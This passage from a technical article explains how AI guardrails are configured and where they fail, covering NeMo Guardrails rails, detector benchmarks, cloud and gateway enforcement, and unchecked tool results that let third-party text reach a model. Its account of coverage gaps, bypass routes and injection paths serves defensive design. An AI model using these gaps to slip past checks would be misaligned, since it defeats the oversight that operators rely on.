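In the 2023 version, the three stages took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a plain call to the model. The runtime had to make the calls one after another because each depended on the previous result. An extra second may be acceptable in a bank's chat window, but a voice assistant needs to respond faster.

NVIDIA has since added a mode that asks the model for the form, the next step and the reply in one call. On Banking, this was about as accurate as separate calls. The score for finding the right form fell from 77% to 75% with text-davinci-003 and rose from 73% to 81% with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Shortening the prompt helped both models more, raising both scores to 86%.

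According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, with the single call the model can predict only something to say as the next step, so it can't start an action in response to a form that it made up itself. In the travel company's case, the assistant could talk about flights but couldn't extend the bus-booking flow to book one. Flows that the developer has written still apply when their form matches.

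Another option is to work out the form without the model. The runtime takes the form of the most similar example if the similarity is above a threshold, and otherwise uses the model. NVIDIA recommends this option only for developers with plenty of examples. It suggests a threshold of 0.75, raised to 0.8 if messages match forms they shouldn't. A higher threshold prevents some false matches but sends more messages to the model, which reduces the time saved.

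### Messages that match no flow

By default, the model generates an answer to any unmatched message. The politics flow is therefore an entry in a list of things to refuse, a kind of list Saltzer and Schroeder advised against.

A developer can reverse this. In the mode that skips the model, a setting assigns a fixed form to every message below the threshold. The bank could set it to `ask off topic` and write a flow that declines any message with that form. In Colang 2.0, the newer version of the language, a flow can wait for any intent that no other flow has handled. NVIDIA's *LLM Flows* gives an example where a question about lemons and limes is given the intent `user asked fruit question`. The example only displays that phrase, but the bank could decline the question instead.

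The assistant would then discuss only subjects on its list, and it would refuse some legitimate questions because it misread their intent. At the accuracy in the 2023 test, it could refuse many, although it would match some misread messages to another permitted form and answer them anyway. This may be a good trade-off for an assistant that moves money, but it would quickly make a general customer-service bot annoying.

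Rasa, another toolkit for building assistants, takes a middle course in its CALM system. As *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security Dialogue Rails* describes it, a model translates the user's message into commands, and ordinary software carries out the valid ones according to the developer's flows. When a request is unclear, a separate component asks the user to clarify it. For example, if a customer mentions a card without saying what to do with it, the component asks whether to freeze, unfreeze or cancel it. The model can still misread a message, but a question gives the customer a chance to correct the mistake before anything happens.

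No recognition system can settle cases in which people disagree about whether a message is on topic. *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security Dialogue Rails* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants to visit Miami, asks about flying there and then asks how to get a pilot's licence. Each question follows naturally from the last, but the final one has nothing to do with booking a trip. Abrupt changes of subject are easier to catch. The tutorial reports that models trained on conversations with off-topic questions inserted were significantly better at deflecting such questions than general-purpose models, including commercial ones.

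NVIDIA now offers a model for restricting topics. In NVIDIA's *Restrict Topics with Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl NIM*, the developer lists the permitted topics and attaches the model as an input rail, which runs on each user message and does not need a canonical form. This rail can't script an exchange, but a developer who only wants to keep an assistant on its subject may not need that.

### Which flows are active

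A dialog rail can run only if the runtime is monitoring for its flow, and the two versions of Colang have opposite rules about whether it does. According to NVIDIA's *Colang Guide*, version 1.0 is still the default and 2.0 is in beta.

In Colang 1.0, every flow in the configuration is active except subflows, which are reusable pieces, such as an authentication step, that run only when another flow calls them. Developers therefore don't have to list dialog rails in the configuration file, as they do input and output rails. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* states that the dialog stage as a whole runs only if the developer has defined at least one user message. Adding the first such definition therefore changes how the assistant handles every message, including those unrelated to it.

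In Colang 2.0, only a flow named `main` is active at the start, and it has to activate the others. A flow that nothing activates or calls "will not be used," according to NVIDIA's *Dialog Rails*. To use input rails, the developer must import the `guardrails` module and define a flow named exactly `input rails`, as NVIDIA's *Input Rails* explains.

A small Colang 2.0 configuration with a rule on politics and a general check on user messages could look like this, adapted from NVIDIA's examples:

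```
import core
import llm
import guardrails

flow main
  activate llm continuation
  activate declining politics

flow user asked political question
  user said "which party should I vote for"
    or user said "who is the best president"

flow declining politics
  user asked political question
  bot say "I can't discuss politics."

flow input rails $input_text
  $safe = await check user utterance $input_text
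  if not $safe
    bot say "I can't respond to that."
    abort

flow check user utterance $input_text -> $safe
  $safe = ..."Is this message appropriate: '{$input_text}'? Answer True or False."
  return $safe
```

The three dots near the end make the runtime use a model to fill in the value. Most of the other lines each have one function, and the table shows what the assistant loses without them.

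| Missing line | What is lost |
|---|---|
| `import core` | The definitions of `user said` and `bot say`, which the other flows use |
| `import llm` | The definition of `llm continuation` |
| `import guardrails` | The machinery that runs input rails; the check stays in the file unused |
| `flow main` | The starting point that activates the other flows |
| `activate llm continuation` | Recognition of similar wording, and the model's replies to messages that no flow covers |
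| `activate declining politics` | The rule on politics; the model answers political questions itself |
| `flow input rails` | The check on user messages, even if the same code exists under another name |
| `abort` | The stop; the customer sees the refusal, but the flow no longer fails and so doesn't halt the message |

A developer would notice some of these omissions within minutes. Without `llm continuation`, the politics rule responds only to the two listed questions, word for word, and most other messages get no reply. Ordinary use is unlikely to reveal omissions that disable a restriction but leave the rest of the assistant running. If the line that activates the politics rule is missing, for example, the assistant still greets customers and answers questions about their accounts. A missing `guardrails` import is just as hard to spot.

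In Colang 1.0, an experimental flow that a developer forgot to remove from the configuration folder still runs, and may make the chatbot refuse questions the bank wants answered. Customers will probably report those refusals. A developer who moves from 1.0 to 2.0 has to watch for the opposite mistake of leaving a needed flow inactive, because flows that used to run just by being in the folder now need a line in `main`.

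Colang 2.0 can also hide a misspelling. If a flow calls another flow that doesn't exist, `llm continuation` lets the model write the missing flow from its name. NVIDIA's example calls `bot ask about hobbies`, which no file defines, and the assistant responds with "What are your hobbies?" This is convenient for small talk, but if the misspelt name belongs to a safety check, the model may write a substitute where a stricter language would have reported an error.

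The beta doesn't yet support the option to log which rails a request activated, which would be the obvious way to catch these mistakes in a running product. During development, a developer can have NVIDIA's command-line tool display every event it processes, then send a political question worded differently from the examples and see whether `user asked political question` appears.

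## Checks run on every message: input and output rails

The politics flow never ran on the mortgage question because the program had to interpret the message before it could pick a rule. An input rail runs whenever a message arrives, without that interpretation step, so it checks both "Would my mortgage be safer if the opposition won?" and "Hello!" An output rail likewise checks every answer the model gives.

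An input rail can still give the wrong result, but it only has to determine whether the message breaks the bank's policy. That is simpler than a dialog rail's task, which requires the model to choose one canonical form for the whole message. Choosing one is hard when a question is about both mortgages and politics.

A developer can also predict when the check will run without guessing how a model will interpret the customer's words. The drawback is that the check adds overhead to every message, and nearly all messages are harmless. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, calls a guardrail "a tax on every request".

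### Listing the checks

In NeMo Guardrails, developers list these checks in a file named `config.yml`. The bank's file might contain:

```
rails:
  input:
    flows:
      - mask sensitive data on input
      - self check input
  output:
    flows:
      - self check output
```

Each entry is the name of a flow, either built into the toolkit or written by the developer. In Colang 1.0, adding a flow to this list is enough to activate it. The runtime starts the input flows when a message arrives, before calling the main model, and the output flows after the model produces an answer. A flow can let the text through, alter it or reject it. If an input flow rejects the message, the customer gets a stock refusal and the bank saves the cost of an answer.

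The order of the entries matters when a flow alters the text. Here the runtime masks personal details before the self-check, which may use a model on another company's servers. If the two lines were reversed, that company would receive the customer's phone number. Developers can run the rails in parallel to save time, but NVIDIA advises against this when an input rail alters the message, because the result may depend on which rail finishes first.

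Input and output rails are the first and last stages of a sequence that NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* lists as input, retrieval, dialog, execution and output. Retrieval rails filter passages from a knowledge base, such as the bank's product leaflets, before they enter the prompt. Dialog rails then choose the next step, and execution rails check the assistant's custom actions and tools. An application without a knowledge base or tools skips the corresponding stages.

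### A yes-or-no question

The flow `self check input` uses a separate request to a language model to check the user's message. In the 2023 version, Rebedea and colleagues inserted the message into a short template to ask the model, yes or no, whether the message would make a language model break moderation policies. They used a matching template for output rails to ask whether the answer was legal, ethical and not harmful to anyone.

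Each template has room for one piece of text, so the checking model receives neither the system prompt nor the earlier turns. A customer's earlier arguments with the assistant therefore can't influence the checker directly, but the checker also lacks the context to interpret a question such as "so which one?"

The output rail is more likely to catch this, because the assistant's reply might be "I'd buy the second company's shares." But a template that covers only law, ethics and harm would probably let that reply through. The bank has to add its own rule to the template, such as a question about whether the answer recommends a particular share.

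The template therefore contains the whole policy. If a developer lists a self-check but supplies no policy prompt, the check can't return a meaningful verdict. It is harder to notice that a prompt leaves out share tips, because the check still runs and returns a verdict on every answer, but it approves the tips.

Ordinary code has to turn the checking model's reply into a decision. The 2023 code for the output check converted the reply to lower case and returned False if it contained the letters "no", and True otherwise. A flow could use False to block the answer. This worked for "No" and "No, it could hurt someone." But the code also returned False for "I cannot judge this", because "cannot" contains "no", and returned True for "Unclear", which let the answer through. A stricter version would approve an answer only after an explicit yes.

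### A greeting that takes five calls

NVIDIA's *Generation Options Reference* shows what happens when every kind of rail in a demonstration assistant handles a simple greeting. The log lists six steps:

| Step | Type of rail |
|---|---|
| `self check input` | Input |
| `generate user intent` | Dialog |
| `generate next step` | Dialog |
| `generate bot message` | Generation |
| `self check output` | Output |
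| `check blocked terms` | Output |

Together, the rails took five model calls, 3.54 seconds and 1,621 tokens. Two of the calls were self-checks, and the other three were the stages of a dialog rail. The check for blocked terms needs no model because it only looks for words on a list.

In a separate sample log on the same page, the dialog rails took longer than the two self-checks combined. Of the request's 2.85 seconds, the dialog rails took 1.40, the input rail 0.56 and the output rail 0.31. A bank that wants its messages checked but has no conversations to script could drop the dialog stage and save about half the time.

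### LLMRails and IORails

NeMo Guardrails has two engines. LLMRails, the default, includes the Colang runtime and can run every type of rail. IORails, which developers have to turn on, doesn't use Colang. It runs input rails, output rails and checks on tools, but it can't script a conversation or save its state between requests.

Under IORails, each rail makes at most one call to a model or outside service, so an assistant with one input rail and one output rail needs at most three calls per message, including the one that writes the answer. The engine was also built to run its rails in parallel. An early release supported only a few of NVIDIA's own checks, which covered unsafe content, forbidden topics and attempts to get around the model's restrictions.

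IORails and LLMRails can read the same configuration file, but according to NVIDIA, a configuration with dialog or retrieval rails goes to LLMRails. If the bank adds even one scripted conversation to an assistant that runs on IORails, the assistant may return to LLMRails, the slower engine.

The engines also respond differently when a developer switches off the dialog rails for a request. LLMRails skips the main model and returns the supplied text after checking it, so some developers use this setting to test text they already have. IORails has no dialog rails to switch off, so it calls the main model anyway and returns a new answer. NVIDIA recommends the `check()` function for testing existing text because it runs the input and output rails without generating anything on either engine.

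### The program has to call the wrapper

Both engines check every message that goes through NeMo Guardrails, but they can't check messages that bypass it. NVIDIA's architecture guide describes the toolkit as a single guardrailed interface that the application calls. The bank's code sends the customer's message to NeMo Guardrails, which calls the model.

A developer can also run the rails on a separate server and request only a verdict from it. In Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026), the application posts a message to the server's `/v1/guardrail/checks` endpoint and receives a status such as "blocked". One server can hold a different configuration for each department. This is convenient, but the application's code then has to send the text, choose the right configuration and stop the message if the status is "blocked".

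In Guardrails AI, each check is a validator that looks for one fault, such as a phone number in an answer. The developer attaches validators to an object called a guard, and they run when the program passes text through it. The guard can wrap a call to the model or check text that already exists.

OpenAI's Guardrails library requires the smallest change to existing code. Programs normally call OpenAI's models through a client, a piece of code that sends requests and returns replies. In OpenAI's *Quickstart*, developers replace that client with a guarded version, `GuardrailsOpenAI` or its asynchronous equivalent, and supply a file of checks. Existing calls stay almost the same, but the reply comes inside a larger object, and a failed check raises an exception that the program must handle.

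The file can assign checks to three stages. Preflight checks run before the model call, input checks run alongside it, and output checks run on the answer. A developer can leave any stage empty, so swapping the client guarantees only that the listed checks get their chance to run. (By default, the library treats a check that crashes as one that found nothing wrong.)

These designs check every message only if the application never calls the model directly. Suppose the bank's chat window uses OpenAI's guarded client, and another team later writes a nightly job that summarises complaints and emails the summaries to customers. If that team imports the ordinary client, the job will work, but none of its text will be checked. The first team's configuration would not show this. Coverage is 1 for traffic through the guarded client, but the bank's overall coverage depends on how much of its traffic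 goes through that client.

Reviewing code for direct calls to the model helps, but someone has to keep doing it. Another option is to place the rails between the application and the model. *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI* (Etikala, 2026) uses NeMo Guardrails as a proxy that inspects an agent's requests without changing the agent's code.

### How well the checks detect

The 2023 moderation experiment by Rebedea and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. They found that two rails together were much more robust than either alone. Using both raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 93% to close to 99%, but also blocked 2% of helpful requests. However, they picked the prompts with the highest harm scores from a public collection, and those are probably easier to recognise than borderline ones.

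More recent tests show how much a guardrail's performance depends on the check a developer chooses. Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) tested two NeMo Guardrails configurations on labelled prompts, some harmless and some meant to override a model's instructions. One configuration searched for suspicious phrases using a long list of text patterns, while the other used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to recognise such prompts.

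| | Text patterns | DeBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts overall | 51% | 89% |
| Harmful prompts blocked | 17% | 82% |
| Harmless prompts allowed | 97% | 98% |
| Median time per check | 14 ms | 45 ms |

Red Hat's comparison of the pattern list to a coin flip is slightly generous, because the published figures imply that about 57% of the prompts were harmful, so a rail that blocked everything would have been right more often. The list also blocked harmless messages for odd reasons. In Red Hat's earlier trial, it blocked a message from someone who wanted to put a laptop into recovery mode, because one pattern was meant to catch attempts to make the assistant "enter" some other "mode".

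The classifier did far better, but most of its refusals could still be mistakes if attacks are rare. Suppose ten in every thousand messages sent through a bank's chat window are attacks. At the rates in the test, the rail would block about eight of them, along with about 23 harmless messages. Nearly three in four refusals would then be mistakes, even though the classifier wrongly blocks only about 2% of harmless messages. A fixed pipeline makes this problem worse than a selective trigger would, because it checks every harmless message and any check can raise a false alarm.

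Results also vary with language and subject. Sendín (2026), in *Inside AI Guardrails*, reports a test on 80,000 Dutch prompts in which the best product, Cisco AI Defense, achieved an F1 score of 0.845. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful prompts that the check flags:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

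*GuardSet-X* (2025) compared 19 guardrail models and found that many did well on some categories of risk and poorly on others. Newer models covered more kinds of risk but sometimes did worse on the common ones. Frustrated users were among the hardest cases, and a bank's support line gets many of them. A bank therefore can't learn much from a single overall score unless the test resembles its own traffic.

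Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* ranks the company's own detector first for detecting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), with a score of 0.81. That may be a fair result, but I would give more weight to a test by someone who doesn't sell one of the products.

*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, October 2026) compared a group of models named Jev with Red Hat's existing guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency.

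In all these tests, as in the 2023 experiment, the checker receives every item, so coverage is always 1. In the Artificial Analysis comparison, every model classified the same 7,232 prompts, and the testers left the assistant's answer blank. If half of a bank's attacks arrived through code that bypassed the wrapper, the DeBERTa rail's 82% would fall to 41% across the bank.

NVIDIA's broader method runs a set of sample interactions through a whole configuration and calculates the percentage that comply with the developer's policies. This can expose a rail that gives the wrong verdict or a flow that fails to match, but not the nightly job, which never uses the configuration. To find that job, the bank would have to send a recognisable test message through each of its products and check whether it appears in the guardrail's log.

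### Vassilev's proof and layered defence

Some critics doubt that filtering every message is worthwhile if a determined person can always find wording that gets past the filter. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made a mathematical version of this objection in a proof published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. NIST announced the published proof in June 2026 and summarised it as showing that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

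In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth. He begins by observing that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt.

He then considers the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose a checker could verify it for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt. This program consists of a part of fixed length and about log₂ n bits to store n, so for large n it is shorter than n. But it outputs a prompt that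 no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt.

Vassilev concludes that some forbidden prompts will evade any guardrail, and he offers a similar argument for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. But his proof doesn't establish this conclusion, because the statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a rail can recognise a request for a share tip without knowing that length. A rail that blocked every message would also be impossible to evade, though it would be useless. Red Hat's test, in which the classifier missed 18% of harmful prompts, is probably better evidence that practical filters will let some through.

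The objection does rule out treating a single filter as sufficient. But even if the conclusion is right, it doesn't favour leaving the check to the main model or an intent recogniser. Either can misjudge a message too, and relying on them adds the risk that the check never runs.

Vassilev reaches much the same conclusion. His proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works, and a prompt that defeated the old rules may fail against updated ones. He recommends that organisations have their own testers keep looking for weaknesses, update their guardrails with the findings, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than the attacker has.

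Using several checks can make attacks considerably harder. As a hypothetical example, if an input rail misses 18% of attacks and an output rail misses 10% of the harmful answers produced by those missed attacks, only 1.8% get through both. Two checks that read the same message with similar models tend to miss the same attacks, so the second catches fewer of the remaining attacks than its own score would lead you to expect. An input and an output rail make a better pair because they read different text. A customer may disguise a request for a share tip, but the answer has to contain the tip to be useful.

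Each extra layer also adds false alarms and delay. Red Hat suggests reducing the delay by using text patterns for a few well-defined cases and sending the rest to the slower classifier.

Some useful layers work without analyzing language. If the bank's assistant can make payments, the payment system can refuse any transfer above £200 that the customer hasn't confirmed in the app. A message that got past every rail could then cause only a small loss.

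## Checks enforced outside the application: gateways and cloud policies

The bank's nightly complaints job went unchecked because one developer imported the ordinary client instead of the guarded one. A large bank might have forty such programs, written by different teams. If each program independently has a 95% chance of having its checks set up correctly, the chance that all forty do is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Training and code review can improve on 95%, but the bank should still expect at least one program to have its checks set up incorrectly.

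The alternative is to have a central security team manage the check at a point that all the programs' traffic passes through. That point could be the cloud service that hosts the models, or a gateway, which is a server that receives requests from the bank's applications and forwards them to a model or a tool. The check then runs even if a developer forgets a parameter or has never heard of the guardrail.

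### One request to Amazon Bedrock at three stages

Amazon Bedrock is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs models from several companies. A Bedrock guardrail is a stored set of checks with its own identifier. It can include filters for harmful content, forbidden topics, particular words and personal data.

AWS has twice changed what makes a Bedrock guardrail run. Suppose the bank's nightly job asks Bedrock to summarize a complaint from a customer who lost money on shares, and the summary ends by recommending another company's shares. The bank has a guardrail that forbids investment advice, but the developer left it out of the request.

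At first, callers had to name the guardrail in each request. The job doesn't name one, so Bedrock passes the complaint to the model and returns the summary, including the share tip. The response looks normal, and the job emails it to the customer.

In March 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a condition for access policies, which determine who may call which AWS service. The condition specifies a guardrail, and AWS rejects any request that doesn't specify the same one. The application's code must still include the guardrail's identifier, but if the developer forgets it, the job fails before the model processes the complaint instead of running unchecked. The developer sees the error, probably during testing, and adds the identifier.

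AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes a third arrangement, which became generally available in April 2026. Large companies usually divide their use of AWS among many accounts, often one per team, under a single management account. An administrator of the management account can now write a policy that names a guardrail and attach it to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or one account. The job's code can then keep sending its original request, which names no guardrail. Bedrock applies the policy for the job's account, checks the complaint, runs the model and checks the summary. If the guardrail detects the share tip, the summary never reaches the customer.

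The complaints team can't weaken this check, because the policy refers to a numbered version of the guardrail that member accounts can't modify. By default, AWS also won't delete a guardrail that a policy is using.

Enforcement raises coverage but doesn't improve detection. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), AWS advertises that the guardrails help block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content. The bank should therefore expect some harmful content to get through even with a coverage of 1.

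### Which calls and which text the policy covers

The policy's coverage is limited, although AWS describes it as applying to every model invocation on Bedrock. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) lists four calls for testing enforcement: `InvokeModel`, `Converse` and their streaming versions, which return the answer piece by piece. The administrator's settings can narrow the coverage further. The table summarises the options in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples*.

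| Setting | What Bedrock checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Calls in the AWS regions listed in the policy | Calls in other regions |
| Models | All models, unless the administrator narrows the list | Excluded models, even if they are also on the included list |
| System prompt: comprehensive (default) | The whole system prompt | Nothing |
| System prompt: selective | Passages the caller has tagged | Everything else, which means the whole system prompt if it has no tags |
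| Messages: comprehensive (default) | The whole conversation | Nothing |
| Messages: selective | Tagged passages, or the whole conversation if it has no tags | Untagged passages, if the caller has tagged others |

Callers put tags around the text that the guardrail should check. This saves money when a program mixes text the company has already approved with text from customers. However, the selective setting gives application teams back some control over what is checked, and AWS recommends it only when administrators trust callers to tag the right content.

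AWS's example policy uses the selective setting for system prompts, so an administrator who copied it would leave every untagged system prompt unchecked. That matters little if the prompt contains only the developer's instructions, but some programs also insert customer records or retrieved documents there.

The option to exclude models is useful because guardrails don't support embedding models, which convert text into vectors for searching. AWS's setup guide warns that calling an embedding model under an enforced guardrail produces an error, so a bank that applied its policy to all models could break its document search. The example policy excludes two embedding models.

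### When enforcement stops the calls themselves

With an organisation policy, the guardrail is in the management account and the programs that need it run in other accounts, so each caller must have permission to use it. AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails* warns that callers without this permission get an access-denied error whenever they call a model through the Invoke or Converse interfaces. It strongly recommends testing the permission from every account and identity before turning enforcement on. AWS doesn't allow sharing a guardrail outside the organisation, so a contractor who runs the bank's chatbot in its own AWS account would need a separate one.

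According to AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies*, a malformed guardrail identifier makes all Bedrock calls across the target organisation fail. At the bank, the chat window, the nightly job and every other Bedrock application would stop working at the same time, so no answers, checked or unchecked, would reach customers.

When each team named its own guardrail, a typing error affected only one application. Central control leaves fewer places to make such an error, but each error does more damage. AWS advises administrators to attach a new policy to a few accounts first and, after every change, to check which policy is in effect for some representative accounts.

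The checks also count towards each member account's usage limits, so a busy application could reach a limit because of a guardrail its own team didn't choose.

### Models hosted outside Bedrock

The organisation policy doesn't affect models that the bank runs on its own servers or calls directly through another company's API. For these, AWS offers `ApplyGuardrail`, a separate call that checks text without running a model. The nightly job would send the complaint to `ApplyGuardrail`, wait for the verdict, call its model, and then send the summary to `ApplyGuardrail` before emailing it.

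This lets the bank use the same guardrail for all its models, but the application's code has to trigger it, even when a developer puts the call in an agent's hooks. If the job left out the second call, the customer would receive the share tip. The access condition and the organisation policy wouldn't prevent this, because the request to the model never reaches Bedrock.

### Defaults at the gateway

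A gateway such as LiteLLM, an open-source proxy, can accept requests in a common format and forward them to models from several suppliers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Sending traffic through LiteLLM doesn't by itself cause any check to run. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* documents a `default_on` setting, which is false unless the administrator changes it.

When `default_on` is false, a LiteLLM guardrail runs only if it is selected. The application can name it in the request, or an administrator with the paid version can attach it to a model or to the application's key. A bank could therefore define several guardrails and send all its traffic through the proxy without checking any of it. When `default_on` is true, the guardrail runs on every request, even if the request names a different guardrail or contains an empty guardrail list.

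This mistake is fairly easy to find from the proxy's responses. A response header lists the guardrails that ran, and a caller can also request a full record, which is empty if none ran. In the paid version, administrators can prevent a team from turning guardrails off, and the proxy returns an error if the team tries.

Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes the same idea applied to agents' tool calls. NeMo Guardrails connects to the MCP Gateway, which handles traffic between agents and tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. Administrators define the rails once, and the gateway applies them to different agents' tool calls. The bank could use this to stop any agent, including those written after the rail, from sending account numbers to an outside service.

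This gateway covers only the tool calls that pass through it, so it doesn't check an agent's replies to customers or calls to functions inside the agent's own program. For chat traffic, Red Hat provides an endpoint that runs rails before and after the model, but it warns that the endpoint "is not a transparent proxy" and may change or drop parts of the request and the response. Red Hat suggests that applications needing features such as tool calling contact the model and the checking service separately, which again makes their code responsible for triggering the check.

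### Microsoft Foundry and the replaced guardrail

Microsoft Foundry, a platform for models and agents, has a safer default than LiteLLM. Microsoft assigns a standard guardrail to models unless the customer chooses another, and customers need approval to turn off the filters on models Microsoft sells directly. Audio models such as Whisper are an exception.

A Foundry guardrail can check text at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool points are in preview and work only for agents. Agent guardrails cover agents built in the Foundry Agent Service, but not other agents that a company has registered with Foundry.

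An agent uses its model's guardrail until someone assigns the agent a different one, which completely replaces the model's. Suppose the bank's security team gives a model a guardrail with filters for personal data and violence. A product team later builds an agent on that model and assigns it a guardrail with only the violence filter. The agent no longer has the personal data filter, even though the security team's settings haven't changed.

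By contrast, if the organisation, the account and the request each specify a guardrail, Bedrock runs all three, and the most restrictive control takes precedence. The product team could add a filter but couldn't remove one by accident.

### Traffic on another route

All these systems check only the traffic that passes through them. A developer who gets a personal API key from a model company can write a program that never contacts Bedrock or the gateway. The bank can prevent most of this by keeping the model companies' keys on the gateway and blocking direct connections from its servers to those companies. Neither step covers a product bought from a supplier that runs its own models.

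Safeguards supplied by a model company can also depend on the route a request takes to the model, as a dispute over a test of election answers in autumn 2026 illustrates. Before the US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study that tested seven AI services on questions voters commonly type into Google. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. For Anthropic's Claude, the figure was one in three.

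In McQue's NPR article *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers did part of their work through its API, the interface that developers' programs use. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes two safeguards on Claude.ai, the company's own chat service. A system prompt gives the model instructions on political neutrality, and a banner directs people with questions about voter registration or polling places to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter service. Developers who use the API shouldn't assume that either safeguard comes with the model.

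However, the lack of neutrality instructions and a banner might make little difference to a study that grades the text of answers, because the instructions don't supply a correct registration deadline and the banner doesn't change the text. The banner would still have given a voter on Claude.ai a link to better information. The nonprofit's internal comparison suggests that missing safeguards don't explain most of Claude's errors, though it is weaker evidence than a published comparison would be.

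OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says that applications built with the company's Responses API or Agents SDK "don't automatically inherit Codex Auto-review", the automatic review available in its coding agent. The statement appears in advice on authorised cybersecurity work, where a mistaken action could damage a real system. Developers have to add their own review, which should compare each proposed action with the scope that the client approved in writing. Similarly, a company can't infer from the Codex instructions on reporting obstacles what its own agent will do.

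### What a central check can't tell

A central check usually has less information about a task than the application that sent it. The bank's wealth managers are allowed to give investment advice and may use an internal assistant to draft it. A filter can't easily distinguish their drafts from the share tips that the public chatbot must not give. An organisation-wide ban on investment advice would therefore make the wealth managers' assistant useless for drafting it.

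LiteLLM documents a case in which a gateway check can block harmless requests. Since version 1.103.0, its guardrails have also scanned the main system prompt in requests that use Anthropic's message format. Every request from two Anthropic applications, Claude Desktop and Cowork, includes a lengthy system prompt. If an administrator has set up a strict filter for prompt attacks, it can block that prompt even if the user typed nothing harmful. Administrators can set many of the guardrails to skip the system prompt, but those guardrails then miss any unsafe text that a program has put there.

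The usual solution is to combine a central baseline with narrower checks. AWS recommends an organisation guardrail for rules that apply everywhere, account guardrails for particular departments, and further guardrails for individual applications. The bank could block leaked card numbers across the organisation and forbid investment advice only in the account that runs the public chatbot, leaving the wealth managers' account with just the baseline.

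For this to work, the baseline has to be short. Because Bedrock always applies the most restrictive control, an application team can't relax a baseline rule that causes trouble and has to ask the central team for a different policy. False alarms also add up. If three guardrails each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they block about 5.9% (1 − 0.98³). Microsoft's replacement rule avoids both problems but risks losing the baseline altogether. A bank that worries most about a forgotten safeguard is probably better off with Bedrock's approach.

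Some rules have to stay in the application because they depend on facts that aren't in the text, such as a bank's record of whether a customer has confirmed a payment.

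## Which text gets checked: tool calls, tool results, reasoning and handoffs

A bank could send all its traffic through one guarded route and still leave much of an agent's text unchecked, because the agent may write tool calls, receive results and pass work to other agents before it answers the customer.

Designers disagree about how much of this text needs a check. Some would check only the user's message and the final answer, because bad text in between usually has to reach the answer before it can hurt the user. Others would check every step that can carry instructions to the model or cause an effect, because an agent can do harm before it writes its answer. For example, it could email a customer's records to the wrong person, and the answer may still look fine.

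*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record and verify what agents do, argues that agents with tools need checks on tool arguments, the state of the task and downstream effects, as well as on input and output text. This reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot without tools, which can do harm only through its answers.

### One question about a gym payment

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant, "Why did Harbour Gym charge me twice?" The run has five steps:

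1. The application sends the customer's message to the model, with a list of tools.
2. The model returns a tool call, `find_payments`, with the argument "Harbour Gym".
3. The application runs the function and gets back two payments, each with a reference that the gym typed.
4. The application calls the model again with the whole conversation, including the result.
5. The model answers that the smaller payment was a joining fee.

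The payment references came from the gym, so a company that has never used the assistant can put text into the model's input.

The table shows where checks run in five systems, assuming the developer attaches every check described below. GuardrailsMiddleware connects NeMo Guardrails to agents built with LangChain, a toolkit for LLM applications. OpenAI's Agents SDK is a library for building agents. The last column shows a pattern AWS published for Strands Agents, its open-source agent toolkit.

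| Step | LLMRails | Guardrails-Middleware | IORails with tool rails | Agents SDK | Strands hooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Input rails | Input rails | Input rails | Input guardrail | Check on the message |
| Tool call | Arguments unchecked | Output rails run, but not on the arguments | Tool name and form of the arguments | Tool guardrail | Check on text arguments |
| Tool result | Unchecked | Unchecked | Form, and link to the call | Tool guardrail | Check on the result's text |
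| Second model call | No check on the result | Input rails run again, but not on the result | Input rails again | None | None |
| Final answer | Output rails | Output rails | Output rails | Output guardrail | None, but a Bedrock guardrail on the model can check it |

All five check the customer's message, but they differ widely on the tool call and its result.

### Tool results on NeMo's default engine

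LLMRails doesn't run input rails on tool results. NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* warns that the toolkit trusts these results by default, so unsafe content in them can influence the model's response.

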